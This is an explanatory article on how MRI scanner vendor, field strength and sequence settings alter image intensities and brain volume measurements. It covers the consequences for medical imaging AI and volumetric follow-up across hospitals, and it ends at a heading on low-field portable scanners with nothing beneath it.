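# How MRI vendor, field strength and sequence settings affect imaging AI across hospitals

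## How MRI pixel values depend on the scanner and its settings

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of the inside of the body from the radio signal that hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat, give off in a strong magnetic field. Hospitals use it to examine organs and tissues such as the brain, heart, prostate and joints. Over the past decade, developers have trained neural networks to do part of the work of reading scans, such as outlining a tumour, measuring a heart chamber or marking a suspicious spot in a prostate. These networks are often less accurate on scans from hospitals that did not supply their training data, partly because the same organ looks different on different scanners.

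Pixel values in computed tomography (CT), an X-ray method, are more comparable between scanners than those in MRI because they sit on a physical scale. A CT number, in Hounsfield units, measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, with water at 0 and air at −1000. MRI brightness has no fixed reference points, so the white matter of one person's brain might have a value of 300 on one machine and 900 on the next, and neither value means anything by itself. *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 Flair MR images to stress test* (Posselt, Avci and colleagues, 2023) notes that the header of a CT image contains the factor that converts stored numbers into Hounsfield units, while an MRI header has no equivalent.

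A radiologist can adjust the display when pixel values differ between scanners, but a network computes directly with those values. Kouw, Loog and colleagues (2017), in *MR Acquisition Invariant Representation Learning*, compared two classifiers that sorted small patches of brain scans into tissue types. One was trained on scans of four people from an old scanner, with 100 patches per tissue from each person. The other was trained on a scan of one person from the new scanner, sometimes with a single patch per tissue. Where the two scanners' images differed strongly, the classifier trained on a single patch per tissue did better on the new scanner.

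### The signal equation

A pulse sequence is the programmed series of radio pulses and magnetic gradients that produces one type of MRI image. The spin echo is the simplest to write down. In the scanner's field the hydrogen nuclei build up a net magnetization along the field. A radio pulse tips this magnetization sideways by 90 degrees, where it rotates and induces a signal in a receiver coil. Then two things happen at once: the magnetization along the field grows back, and the sideways part that produces the signal fades. A second radio pulse brings the fading signal together into an echo, which the scanner records, and after a set interval the whole cycle starts again. The brightness of a pixel comes out as

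S = k · PD · (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) · e^(−TE/T2)

S is the signal, and PD is the proton density, the amount of hydrogen that can contribute to it. The operator chooses TR, the repetition time between one 90-degree pulse and the next, and TE, the echo time between the 90-degree pulse and the echo. T1 and T2 are properties of the tissue. T1 sets how fast the magnetization recovers. *Virtual Scanner Games* (2023), a set of web tutorials on MRI physics, explains it as the time after which the remaining recovery has shrunk to 37% of its full value. T2 sets how fast the signal fades, with 37% remaining after one T2. The factor k covers everything else, including coil sensitivity, receiver gain and the scaling that the reconstruction program applies before it stores the image as whole numbers.

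With a short TR, tissues with a long T1 have little time to recover and look dark in the resulting T1-weighted image. With a long TR and a long TE, tissues with a long T2 keep their signal and look bright in the resulting T2-weighted image. Both kinds of image mix proton density, T1 and T2 in arbitrary units. The mixture is useful in the clinic because T1 and T2 differ between grey and white matter and disease often alters them, as the review *Neuro MR Principles* (2007) explains.

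### One brain at 1.5T and at 3T

Most hospital scanners have a main magnet of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T), a measure that radiologists call field strength. Stanisz, Odrobina and colleagues (2005), in *T1, T2 relaxation and magnetization transfer in tissue at 3T*, measured relaxation times at 3T and compared them with values at 1.5T. Kouw and colleagues list the times for both field strengths, in milliseconds, next to proton densities from another source:

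| Tissue | PD | T1 at 1.5T | T1 at 3T | T2 at 1.5T | T2 at 3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 77 | 884 | 1,084 | 72 | 69 |
| Grey matter | 86 | 1,124 | 1,820 | 95 | 99 |

Take a T1-weighted spin echo with a TR of 500 ms and a TE of 15 ms, and set k to 1. At 1.5T, white matter gives 77 × (1 − e^(−500/884)) × e^(−15/72), which is 77 × 0.432 × 0.812, or 27.0. Grey matter gives 86 × 0.359 × 0.854, or 26.4. The ratio is 1.02, so the two tissues are almost equally bright. Now move the same brain to 3T and leave TR and TE alone, then repeat both calculations with a TE of 90 ms:

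| TE | Field strength | White matter | Grey matter | White-to-grey ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 1.5T | 27.0 | 26.4 | 1.02 |
| 15 ms | 3T | 22.9 | 17.8 | 1.29 |
| 90 ms | 1.5T | 9.5 | 12.0 | 0.80 |
| 90 ms | 3T | 7.7 | 8.3 | 0.93 |

At the short TE, white matter is 2% brighter than grey matter on the weaker magnet, a barely visible difference, and 29% brighter at 3T. At the long TE, grey matter is the brighter tissue, and the contrast is weaker at 3T. Only the ratios between tissues matter in this comparison. The signals look smaller at 3T because k is held at 1, whereas in a real scanner it rises with the field. If two scanners differed only in k, multiplying every pixel value by the same number would correct the difference, and the simplest forms of intensity standardization, which rescale image brightness, do that. But this multiplication leaves the ratio between two tissues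 unchanged, so it can't turn a ratio of 1.02 into 1.29.

Both the size and the direction of these changes are somewhat doubtful. Stanisz and colleagues measured tissue outside the body, and their grey and white matter came from cattle. *Quantitative Magnetization Transfer and Relaxation in Tissues at 3T*, a conference abstract by Stanisz, Odrobina and colleagues with the same 3T values, reports three samples of each tissue. From 1.5T to 3T, T1 rose by 62% in grey matter and 22% in white matter, while T2 did not change significantly.

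Relaxation times measured in living brains differ from those in the cattle tissue. Wansapura, Holland and colleagues (1999), in *NMR relaxation times in the human brain at 3.0 Tesla*, found a T1 of 1,331 ms in grey matter and 832 ms in white. For 1.5T, *Technical feasibility of Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting on a 1.5T MRI-Linac* (2020) cites published ranges of 998–1,304 ms and 608–756 ms. Using the midpoints of those ranges, with other values unchanged, the ratio at the short TE falls slightly from 1.26 at 1.5T to 1.21 at 3T, whereas it rose sharply with the cattle tissue times. The 3T times that Posselt and colleagues measured in ten volunteers (1,616 ms and 999 ms) give 1.24. However, the 1.5T ratio could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.50, depending on which values in the published ranges are used. A review, *What are normal relaxation times of tissues at 3 T?*, found published values for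 white matter at 3T between 699 and 1,735 ms. The equation is therefore a good guide to which settings matter, but it poorly predicts how much two particular scanners will differ.

### What else changes with field strength

T1 shortens as the field gets weaker. *In vivo T1 and T2 relaxation time maps of brain tissue* (O'Reilly and Webb, 2021) reports T1 values of 327 ms in grey matter and 275 ms in white matter at 50 millitesla, a sixtieth of 3T, so the two tissues recover at similar speeds.

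A stronger magnet also gives more signal for the same noise. In theory, the signal-to-noise ratio doubles from 1.5T to 3T. *Comparison of structural MRI brain measures between 1.5 and 3 T* (Buchanan, Muñoz Maniega and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that found a gain of only 25% in clinical practice. Hospitals can use the extra signal for thinner slices or shorter scans, so 3T images often differ from 1.5T images in resolution as well as noise.

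Stronger fields also cause more distortion. Air, bone and soft tissue differ in susceptibility, the degree to which they magnetize, so the field becomes uneven where they meet, such as near the sinuses and ears. The scanner uses a signal's frequency to locate it, so an uneven field puts signal in the wrong place. The distortion is worst in fast sequences, such as those used for diffusion. Buchanan and colleagues had to add a correction step for their 3T diffusion scans that their 1.5T processing did not include.

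Their two scanners also show that field strength rarely changes alone. The 1.5T scanner was made by GE and had a head coil with 8 receiving elements, while the 3T scanner was made by Siemens and had a head coil with 32. The scanners also differed in their T1-weighted sequences, timing and voxel size (the dimensions of the small box of tissue that each pixel represents), which was 1 × 1 × 1.3 mm against 1 × 1 × 1 mm. Differences between the two sets of images therefore can't be attributed to field strength alone.

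### Sequences and timing

For the T1-weighted brain scan that most analysis software expects, the scanner usually inverts the magnetization, waits for an inversion time (TI) while each tissue recovers at its own T1, and then collects a train of fast echoes, rather than using a plain spin echo. Siemens calls its version MPRAGE, GE has IR-FSPGR and the related BRAVO, and Philips has turbo field echo (TFE), although *Superpixel-ComBat modeling*, a study of differences between scanners, lists MPRAGE as common on Philips machines as well. These sequences are similar, but their settings differ. *The impact of placental genomic risk for schizophrenia and birth asphyxia* describes a project that used a TI of 1,000 ms for Siemens MPRAGE and 400 ms for GE BRAVO. The flip angle, which is how far each readout pulse tips the magnetization, was 7 degrees on the Siemens scanner and 12 on the GE. The TFE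 scan in *A high-resolution 7-Tesla fMRI dataset from complex natural stimulation* has a TI of 900 ms and a flip angle of 8 degrees, much closer to the Siemens settings.

Vendors also define TR differently. In the schizophrenia project, the header lists a TR of 2,730 ms for the Siemens scanner and about 8 ms for the GE scanner, because Siemens measures from one inversion to the next and GE from one readout pulse to the next. Sorting scans by the TR in the header therefore makes them look much more different than they physically are.

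Settings can differ even among scanners of the same make and field strength. *Disease-Specific Regions Outperform Whole-Brain Approaches in Identifying Progressive Supranuclear Palsy* pooled scans from four centres that all ran MPRAGE on Siemens 3T scanners. TE still ranged from 2.96 to 4.43 ms and TI from 900 to 1,200 ms, and the four machines ran three different software releases. In *Optimizing the Magnetization-Prepared Rapid Gradient-Echo (MP-RAGE) Sequence*, lengthening TI from 850 to 1,200 ms raised the average brightness of brain tissue by about 17%, from 361 to 421. The contrast between grey and white matter, relative to noise, changed by less than 4% once the researchers had optimized the readout. Those images would look much alike to a radiologist, but a network that takes in raw values would receive higher values for brain tissue at the longer TI.

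For disease of the white matter the important sequence is FLAIR, short for fluid-attenuated inversion recovery. It is a T2-weighted scan with an inversion pulse in front, and its signal follows

S = k · PD · (1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) + e^(−(TR−TE_last)/T1)) · e^(−TE/T2)

where TE_last is the time of the last echo in the train. The trick is to read out just as the recovering signal of cerebrospinal fluid, the water around the brain, passes through zero, so that bright lesions next to it stand out. Kouw and colleagues give the fluid a T1 of 4,313 ms at 3T. With a TR of 9,000 ms, and leaving out the small TE_last term, the signal crosses zero at a TI of about 2,490 ms. One Siemens scanner in *Standardized Assessment of Automatic Segmentation of White Matter Hyperintensities* (2019), a competition between programs that outline white-matter lesions, used a TR of 9,000 ms and a TI of 2,500 ms.

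Across all five scanners in that competition, the FLAIR TE ranged from 82 to 279 ms and the slice thickness from 0.56 to 3 mm. The 279 ms TE comes from a three-dimensional scan. Many such scans vary their radio pulses along a long train of echoes to stop the signal from fading, so their nominal TE does not weight the image as the same TE would in the equation. Posselt and colleagues warn that the header does not record such techniques.

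They also tested how TE and TI affect lesion-finding networks. They took FLAIR scans of 20 people with multiple sclerosis from a 1.5T Philips scanner and used the FLAIR equation to compute how each scan would have looked at a grid of 49 combinations of TE and TI. They then ran two networks on the computed scans and measured F1, which falls when a network misses lesions or reports false ones. At the scanner's own settings, the networks scored 0.61 and 0.44. Scores dropped towards the edges of the grid, most clearly where a short TE and a short TI left little contrast between lesions and the surrounding white matter. This happened even though both networks had trained on scans from several vendors and field strengths.

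Posselt and colleagues conclude that echo time (TE) matters more than inversion time (TI). But they compared the effect of each per millisecond, and across real protocols TI varied by about 700 ms and TE by only 66 ms, so they probably understate the importance of TI. They also used simulated images, which differed from real scans of volunteers by up to 19% in white matter.

### Slice thickness, coils and reconstruction

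A voxel that straddles two tissues shows a weighted average of both. A 3 mm thick lesion lying wholly inside a 5 mm slice fills 60% of the voxel's depth and keeps 60% of its contrast with the surroundings, while in 1 mm slices some voxels would show it at full contrast. Slice thickness can vary even on the same scanner. The 167 people in *White matter hyperintensity and stroke lesion segmentation and differentiation* (2017) were all scanned on the same 1.5T GE machine, but under three protocols, which used 5 mm FLAIR slices with 1.5 mm gaps, 5 mm slices with 1 mm gaps, and 4 mm slices with no gaps. A small lesion that falls in a gap may barely appear in the image.

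The receiver coil also affects pixel brightness. A modern head coil is an array of small elements around the skull, and each element picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue. Without correction, the outer brain looks brighter than the middle, and the slope is steeper with 32 small elements than with 8 larger ones. This smooth change in brightness, caused by the coils rather than the tissue, is called a bias field. The transmit coil contributes to it too. At 3T, the radio wavelength in water-like tissue is only about 26 cm, half its length at 1.5T and close to the width of a body, so the waves interfere and tip the magnetization by different angles in different places. Because of both coil effects, k in the equation varies from one pixel to the next. White matter at the back of the head can then be brighter than white matter near the centre, and a network that relies on brightness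 may classify them as different tissues.

Scanners can remove much of this shading before the image is displayed. The correction is called Prescan Normalize on Siemens scanners, PURE on GE and CLEAR on Philips. It uses a quick calibration scan to map how sensitive the coil array is at each point, often by comparing it with the large coil built into the tunnel, and then evens out the image. Operators can usually switch the correction on or off, so two scans from the same machine on the same day can have different shading.

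Researchers often add their own correction for shading. Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners*, ran a program called N4 on every scan they trained with. N4 estimates a smooth field from the image itself and divides it out. It needs no calibration scan, but it cannot distinguish a coil's shading from a real, gradual change in tissue.

The last step is reconstruction, in which a Fourier transform turns the scan's raw data, which are samples of spatial frequencies (k-space), into an image. The reconstruction program also combines the coil's channels, may smooth or sharpen the image, and may fill in frequencies that the scanner never measured. Buchanan and colleagues list 1 mm pixels within the slice for their 1.5T scans, but the scanner sampled a 192 × 192 grid over 256 mm, which is one sample every 1.33 mm. Reconstruction reached the smaller pixel size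 by filling the unmeasured parts of k-space with zeros, so software that reads only the stored pixel size will overestimate the detail in the image.

The large vendors now also sell neural network reconstruction, under names such as AIR Recon DL (GE), Deep Resolve (Siemens) and SmartSpeed (Philips). The vendor trains a network on pairs of good and degraded data to produce a clean image from a short or noisy scan. TR and TE may stay the same, in which case the signal equation predicts no change in contrast. But noise texture and edge sharpness do change, and a diagnostic network that later reads the images may have learned to depend on either. The cleaner images could just as well help that network. A hospital can get the new reconstruction through a software upgrade while keeping the same magnet, coil and protocol, so staff who compare only the main scan settings before and after would find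 no difference. Diffusion scans have another setting that varies between sites, the b-value, which sets how strongly water movement darkens the image.

### Telling the scanner from the patients

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate the patient's true anatomy from the image that a scanner makes of it. In an acquisition shift, the anatomy is the same but the image changes because the scanner or protocol differs. In a population shift, the patients differ, for instance in age or sex, and in a prevalence shift, the share of patients with the disease differs. Population and prevalence shifts are both changes in case mix, the make-up of the patients at a site.

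One example is a tumour-outlining model trained on high-resolution 3T research scans of mostly older patients and then used on scans of younger patients from ordinary 1.5T scanners. If it does worse there, the cause may be the field strength, but it may also be the patients' age, since younger brains differ in size and appearance and have different kinds of tumour.

Comparisons between two hospitals nearly always have this problem, because equipment and patients differ together. A university hospital is more likely to have the newest 3T scanner and to receive the difficult referrals. The schizophrenia project had the same problem within a single study. Patients made up 38% of the people scanned on its 1.5T Siemens scanner (116 patients and 187 controls), but about 17% of those scanned on the two GE 3T scanners that replaced it. A network trained on the pooled scans could get part of its accuracy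 from recognizing the scanner.

Two measures of accuracy are common in this field, and both depend on which patients are scanned. The Dice score compares a model's outline with an expert's. It is twice the area they share divided by the sum of the two areas, which gives 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical outlines. The same small error at the edge lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one, so a hospital whose patients have small lesions can see lower scores with the same model and scanner.

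The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with 0.5 as chance. It depends on how advanced the disease is and how healthy the healthy cases look, but not on how common the disease is.

Other measures, including accuracy and F1, depend directly on prevalence, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes. A model that correctly identifies 90% of diseased patients and 90% of healthy ones has an F1 of 0.90 when half the patients have the disease. When one in ten has it, false positives are as numerous as true positives and F1 falls to 0.64, even though the model and scanner are the same.

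The cleanest way to separate scanner effects from differences between patients is to scan the same people on different machines. Hays and colleagues used scans of one healthy man from 116 machines. The volumes a program measured for his brain regions varied between scanners by about 4% in the thalamus and 9% in the white matter of the cerebellum (standard deviation as a share of the mean), before any attempt to make the images more alike. Some of this variation would appear even on a single machine, because repeat scans never agree perfectly. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes a dataset in which 20 people each went through six 3T scanners, and nine of them also had five extra scans on one machine, which gives a baseline for repeat error.

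Hospitals rarely have such data when they install a model, and misjudging the cause of a shift can lead them to the wrong fix. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a scanner change and a change in disease prevalence can shift a model's outputs in much the same way but need different fixes. Light recalibration of the outputs can correct for a change in prevalence if nothing else has changed. Methods that compensate for a new scanner fail when the actual change is in prevalence.

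## Brain volumes measured in the same people at 1.5T and 3T

Several research groups have scanned the same people at 1.5T and 3T and compared the brain volumes that software computed from the two scans. Doctors can use these volumes to track dementia and multiple sclerosis, in which the brain shrinks faster than in normal ageing. Over years of follow-up, the field strength may change because the hospital replaces its scanner or the patient moves to another hospital.

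One of the largest comparisons used the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a long-running Edinburgh study of older people. Buchanan and colleagues scanned 105 of them at age 82, first at 1.5T and about ten weeks later at 3T. For the 91 with good scans from both, they ran FreeSurfer, a program that labels the parts of the brain and computes their volumes. Cortical grey matter, the brain's folded outer layer, measured 393 ml at 1.5T and 433 ml at 3T, 10.2% more. White matter rose by 7.0% and total grey matter by 8.9%, while the fluid in and around the brain fell by 4.4%. Ageing can't explain the rise, because ten weeks of it would shrink the brain slightly.

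The average difference across their summary measures ranged from −13.2% to 39.1%, but both extremes come from diffusion scans, not volume measurements. The lowest is for radial diffusivity, which measures how freely water moves across nerve fibres, and the highest is for the average strength of the connections in a map of the brain's wiring. Software caused part of the diffusion difference. The team had used newer programs for the 3T diffusion scans, and they also processed ten people's 3T scans with the older ones. Fractional anisotropy, a measure of how strongly water movement follows one direction, was 3.4 to 24.8% higher with the newer programs, depending on the fibre tract.

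Although the volumes differed, people kept much the same order on both scanners. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when the differences between people are identical on both machines and 0 when they are unrelated. They count anything above 0.75 as excellent. The ICC was 0.993 for fluid, 0.892 for cortical grey matter and 0.824 for white matter. Averages were lower for the volumes of 68 cortical regions (0.75), deep structures (0.59) and cortical thickness (0.50). But studies they cite found ICCs as low as 0.8 for whole-brain measures when people were scanned twice on the same machine, so changing the scanner reduced consistency only a little at that scale.

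### Whether the magnet caused the difference

The two Edinburgh scanners differed in much more than field strength, including the vendor. In *Robustness of Automated Methods for Brain Volume Measurements*, Heinen, Bouvy and colleagues (2016) used two Philips scanners. They scanned ten people, with an average age of 64, at both field strengths on the same day and ran three widely used programs on the images. With FreeSurfer, total brain volume averaged 1,016 ml at 1.5T and 1,013 ml at 3T. With FSL it rose from 1,042 to 1,049 ml, and with SPM it fell from 1,062 to 1,020 ml, or 4%. FreeSurfer's average changed least, but its total brain volumes were less accurate than those of SPM and FSL when compared with outlines drawn by hand on 3T scans of another 20 volunteers.

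FreeSurfer was also much less consistent for intracranial volume, the space inside the skull, which it estimated at an average of 1,456 ml at 1.5T and 1,355 ml at 3T. Researchers often divide brain volume by intracranial volume to adjust for head size. With these averages, the brain fills 69.8% of the skull at 1.5T and 74.8% at 3T, a relative rise of 7% that comes almost entirely from the lower intracranial estimate at 3T.

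In a Saudi study, *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, Alelyani, Gameraddin and colleagues (2026) scanned 38 healthy adults, 26 years old on average, on a 1.5T GE scanner and a 3T Siemens scanner on the same day. Vendor and field strength therefore both changed, as they had in the Edinburgh study. Both scans had 1 mm voxels. In FreeSurfer, total brain volume was 0.6% lower at 3T, the cortex 0.9% higher and white matter 1.8% lower. Some deep structures differed more. The accumbens, a nucleus of about half a millilitre on each side, was 36.1% larger at 3T, the putamen 13.1% larger and the amygdala 10.1% larger, while the thalamus was 6.6% smaller.

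They report that the whole-brain differences were not significant, but their printed p-values match a test for two separate groups, not the paired test they describe in their methods. The lateral ventricles, two fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, were 10.7% larger at 3T, with a p-value of 0.18 and an ICC of 0.998. With volumes that consistent, a paired test on 38 people would give a p-value far below 0.001. The sizes of the differences are therefore a better guide than the p-values.

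*FLAIR-only joint volumetric analysis of brain lesions and atrophy* (Goodkin, Prados and colleagues, 2020) used scans of 66 people from six European centres who had had a first attack of symptoms that suggested multiple sclerosis. Each person was scanned at both 1.5T and 3T within a week. A program called GIF measured their cortical grey matter at 503.4 ml at 1.5T and 501.8 ml at 3T.

| Study | People | Scanner at 1.5T and at 3T | Program | Grey matter at 3T |
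|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | 91, aged 82 | GE, Siemens | FreeSurfer 6.0 | +8.9% |
| Alelyani and colleagues | 38, average age 26 | GE, Siemens | FreeSurfer 7.1 | +0.2% |
| Heinen and colleagues | 10, average age 64 | Philips, Philips | FreeSurfer 5.3 | −0.5% |
| Heinen and colleagues | same | same | FSL 5.0 | +0.4% |
| Heinen and colleagues | same | same | SPM12 | −3.3% |
| Goodkin and colleagues | 66, average age 35 | several vendors | GIF | −0.3% (cortex only) |

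So a 9% rise in grey matter is not a general property of 3T scans. The change of vendor doesn't explain it either, since the Saudi study made the same vendor change and found almost no difference in grey matter. Voxel size is a more likely cause. The Edinburgh scans had 1.3 mm slices at 1.5T and 1 mm slices at 3T, while the Saudi and Dutch studies used about 1 mm on both magnets. When Heinen and colleagues resampled their scans to 3 mm slices, FreeSurfer's grey matter volume changed by 5%, compared with 1% between the magnets. This shows that FreeSurfer is sensitive to resolution, but 3 mm is much coarser than 1.3 mm, so the test doesn't show how much of the 9% comes from resolution.

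Age may also have played a part, because the Edinburgh volunteers were 82 and small measurement errors matter more in the thin cortex of an old brain. The Saudi team also reports using FreeSurfer's longitudinal mode, which processes all of a person's scans from a common starting point and so tends to make their volumes more similar.

### Why software can find more tissue at 3T

Voxels on the surface of the cortex usually hold both tissue and fluid, so the program has to estimate where the tissue ends. If contrast is weak or the image is noisy, it can place the edge too far in and count thin slivers of cortex as fluid. In the Edinburgh scans, the cortex measured on average 0.089 mm thicker at 3T. That is less than a tenth of a voxel, but the cortex has such a large surface that even a small shift adds many millilitres to its volume. The surface area also measured 12.3% larger at 3T. Buchanan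 and colleagues compare this to a coastline, which gets longer when measured with a finer ruler, because smaller voxels follow the folds more closely.

The clearest evidence comes from *Automated segmentation of cerebral deep gray matter from MRI scans* (Chu, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2017), which scanned 14 people with multiple sclerosis and 15 healthy controls twice on a 1.5T GE scanner and twice on a 3T Siemens scanner. A program called FSL-FIRST measured four deep grey matter nuclei, which lie in the middle of the brain. Their total volume was 3.9% larger at 3T in the patients and 5.9% larger in the controls. An expert then outlined the nuclei by hand on the scans of one patient and one control. At 1.5T, the program had drawn the caudate, a nucleus beside the ventricles, too small on the side facing the fluid. Its edge on the side facing the white matter was about equally good at both field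 strengths. The 3T outlines were larger and closer to the expert's, so the extra volume in these two brains was real tissue that the program had missed at 1.5T. Two brains are a small sample, though, and the study also found an error in the other direction. A companion program that separates brain from skull cut away too much of the brain at 3T.

Small structures show large percentage differences because an error at the edge is a larger share of their volume. A sphere with the volume of one accumbens, about 500 mm³, has a radius of 4.9 mm, and moving its edge outward by 0.5 mm, half a voxel, makes it 34% larger. The same shift makes a sphere with the volume of one thalamus, about 8,500 mm³, only 12% larger. An edge error too small to notice on screen could therefore account for nearly all of the 36% rise in the Saudi study.

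Better contrast doesn't always increase the measured tissue volume. In the Saudi scans, the ventricles were larger at 3T and the thalamus smaller, while Chu and colleagues found that the thalamus was 2.7% larger at 3T in patients and 5.7% larger in controls. SPM also measured a smaller brain volume at 3T in the Dutch study. Each program combines brightness with built-in assumptions about where a structure lies, so a change in contrast can move the structure's measured edges in either direction.

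Measured lesion volumes differ much more between field strengths than whole-tissue volumes do. In the patients of Goodkin and colleagues, whose grey matter volume was the same on both magnets, an automated program found a median lesion volume of 3.38 ml at 1.5T and 6.48 ml at 3T. A person who outlined every bright spot in some of the same patients also found more at 3T, with a median of 5.51 ml against 3.84 ml, so much of the extra volume is visible to people too. Doctors follow multiple sclerosis partly by the growth of lesions, so a patient who moved from a 1.5T to a 3T scanner could seem to have got much worse within a week.

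### How a high correlation can go with a large offset

For two scanners, the ICC that Buchanan and colleagues report is

ICC = 2 · cov / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the volumes on each scanner and cov is their covariance, which measures how far the two sets of volumes rise and fall together. If a 3T scanner added 40 ml to everyone's cortex, none of these terms would change and the ICC would stay the same. Pearson's correlation also ignores a constant offset. A stricter version of the ICC, which measures agreement and not just consistency, adds the square of the average difference to the bottom of the fraction.

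In the Saudi study, the printed ICC for the accumbens is 0.819, which counts as excellent. The standard deviations were 191 and 279 mm³, and the average volume rose by 362 mm³. Including that increase in the calculation lowers the ICC to 0.38, which counts as poor. Both figures are valid, but the higher one applies to a study that ranks people all scanned on one scanner, and the lower one to a hospital that compares a new 3T volume with an old 1.5T volume.

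Whether an offset between 1.5T and 3T matters in follow-up depends on how fast the brain changes. In *Automated Template-Based Hippocampal Segmentations from MRI*, Macdonald, Leung and colleagues (2014) measured the left hippocampus, which shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. They used scans of 18 patients and 18 healthy controls from the large, multi-centre Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Each person was scanned at both field strengths at the start and again a year later. The measured loss over the year was 4.0% at 1.5T and 3.6% at 3T in the patients, and 0.1% and 0.4% in the controls. The rates at the two field strengths agree fairly well because each compares two scans taken at the same field strength, so a constant offset cancels.

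The offset doesn't cancel if the patient changes scanners between the two scans. In the Saudi study, the hippocampus was 1.7% larger at 3T, so a patient who lost 4.0% of hippocampal volume and moved from 1.5T to 3T would seem to have lost only 2.4%. In the patients of Macdonald and colleagues, automated volumes were about 2% smaller at 3T, which would make the same loss look like 6.0%. Buchanan and colleagues found an offset of 6.6% for deep grey matter as a whole. If the hippocampus had that offset, it would seem to have grown by 2%.

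Cut-offs have a similar problem. Some software compares a patient's volume with those of healthy people and flags anything below the fifth percentile. Suppose a hospital computed that cut-off from the 1.5T scans in the Saudi study. The thalamus averaged 16,989 mm³ with a standard deviation of 1,601, so if the volumes follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is 14,355 mm³. At 3T the average in the same healthy people was 15,873 mm³, and 17% of them would fall below the cut-off instead of 5%. For the putamen the error goes the other way. The 1.5T cut-off is 8,169 mm³, which is 17% below the 1.5T average but 27% below the 3T average. Almost no healthy person would be flagged at 3T, but the software would miss patients whose putamen had shrunk by a fifth.

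An offset is just as harmful when patients and controls come from different scanners. In the study by Chu et al., deep grey matter averaged 32.2 ml in patients and 35.0 ml in controls at 1.5T, a gap of 2.8 ml. At 3T the averages were 33.4 and 37.0 ml, a gap of 3.6 ml. Part of the gap reflects age, since the patients were 12 years older on average. If all the patients had been scanned at 3T and all the controls at 1.5T, the gap would have been 1.6 ml. With the scanners swapped, it would have been 4.8 ml. *MRI field strength predicts Alzheimer's disease* shows how ignoring field strength in the ADNI scans can bias a neural network's predictions in the same way.

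If enough people are scanned on both scanners, a correction is possible. Buchanan and colleagues used 90% of their volunteers to fit a straight line that predicts a person's 1.5T value from the 3T value, then tested it on the rest. The line explained between 62% and 99% of the variation between people for whole-brain volumes, but 13% for the left pallidum, one of the smallest nuclei. A correction from healthy people may also fit patients badly. In Chu's study, volumes were 5.9% higher at 3T in the controls and 3.9% higher in the patients. Correcting the patients' 3T volumes by the controls' 5.9% would give an average of 31.5 ml, which is 0.7 ml below their true 1.5T average and would add a quarter to the 2.8 ml gap between the groups. With so few people, though, the difference between the two percentages may be chance.

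### Training on one field strength or on both

Macdonald and colleagues measured the hippocampus with a program that outlines a new scan by comparing it with a library of scans that people have already outlined. Every scan in the library was from a 1.5T magnet, so 3T scans posed the same problem as they would for a neural network trained only at 1.5T. The program's outlines matched those of two human experts about as well on the 3T scans as on the 1.5T scans, with Dice scores close to 0.9 at both field strengths. The AUC for separating patients from controls by volume was 0.833 at 1.5T and 0.836 at 3T. A hospital's ordinary scans might be harder, because the researchers had left out people with poor scans and ADNI had already corrected the images for distortion and shading.

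*Field strength-dependent performance variability in deep learning-based analysis of magnetic resonance imaging* tested neural networks on public breast, pancreas and spine scans, split into 1.5T and 3T sets. A network trained on the 3T scans alone could do better than one trained on both sets. That is surprising, because the combined set includes all the 3T scans and more training data usually helps.

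Data quality could explain it. People draw more consistent outlines when they can see the edges, and the two experts in the hippocampus study agreed slightly but significantly better at 3T, where the boundary between grey and white matter was clearer. If the 1.5T outlines in a public collection are less accurate, a network trained on them may learn some of their errors. The 1.5T scans may also be noisier or come from older protocols. If this explanation is right, field strength itself matters less than the quality of the particular images and outlines collected at each strength.

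Scans grouped by field strength also differ in patients, hospitals and often sequences, so comparing the groups can't show which difference made the model perform worse. Peng (2026) found that a change of sequence, more than a change of hospital or network design, was the main obstacle to outlining the pancreas on new scans. If the 1.5T and 3T pancreas scans use different mixes of sequences, part of the apparent effect of field strength is due to sequence. A fair test would scan the same patients on both magnets, use one set of outlines for both, and train on equal numbers of scans from each.

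In two studies of other organs, the field strength of the test scans made little difference. *A comprehensive framework for multi-class prostate cancer classification using biparametric MRI* reports that a network that outlines the prostate had Dice scores of 0.935 at 3T and 0.928 at 1.5T in external testing. In *Improving the generalizability of convolutional neural network-based segmentation on CMR images* (2019), a heart segmentation network trained only on 1.5T scans did about as well at 3T, after the researchers excluded a few failed cases.

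The most detailed test of single-field training in the brain used CATNUS, a network that outlines 13 nuclei in the thalamus. Feng, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained it on 24 people scanned on one 3T Siemens scanner. They then ran it on scans of the man Hays and colleagues studied, taken on 20 scanners from the three large vendors, ten at 1.5T and ten at 3T. In the pictures they show from six of those scanners, the outlines look smooth and much alike at both field strengths.

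The measured volumes were less stable than the pictures suggest. Across the 20 scanners, the network's estimates of the man's thalamus volume had a standard deviation of 6.2% of the mean, compared with 4.0% for FreeSurfer on the same scans. For the small anterior group of nuclei, the network's figure was 15.8%. Nobody had outlined these scans by hand, so the test measures only the network's consistency and would miss an error it repeated on every scanner.

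Feng and colleagues also tested the network on five other people, each scanned on four 3T scanners. Its measurements of thalamus volume still varied by 5.8%, almost as much as in the test that mixed both field strengths. Most of the instability seems to come from differences between scanners other than field strength, and training at 3T did not make the measurements consistent even across 3T scanners.

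Using a program to redraw each scan with the contrast of a chosen reference scan before analysis did reduce the variation across the 20 scanners, from 6.2% to 1.1% for the network and from 4.0% to just under 2% for FreeSurfer. The result was the same whether the reference came from the network's own training study or from a Philips scanner in an unrelated study of ageing. The network could thus give consistent results with an unfamiliar contrast, as long as every scan had the same one. SynthSeg, a brain-outlining network trained on synthetic scans with random contrasts, does not need a common contrast.

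## Portable scanners at very low field strength

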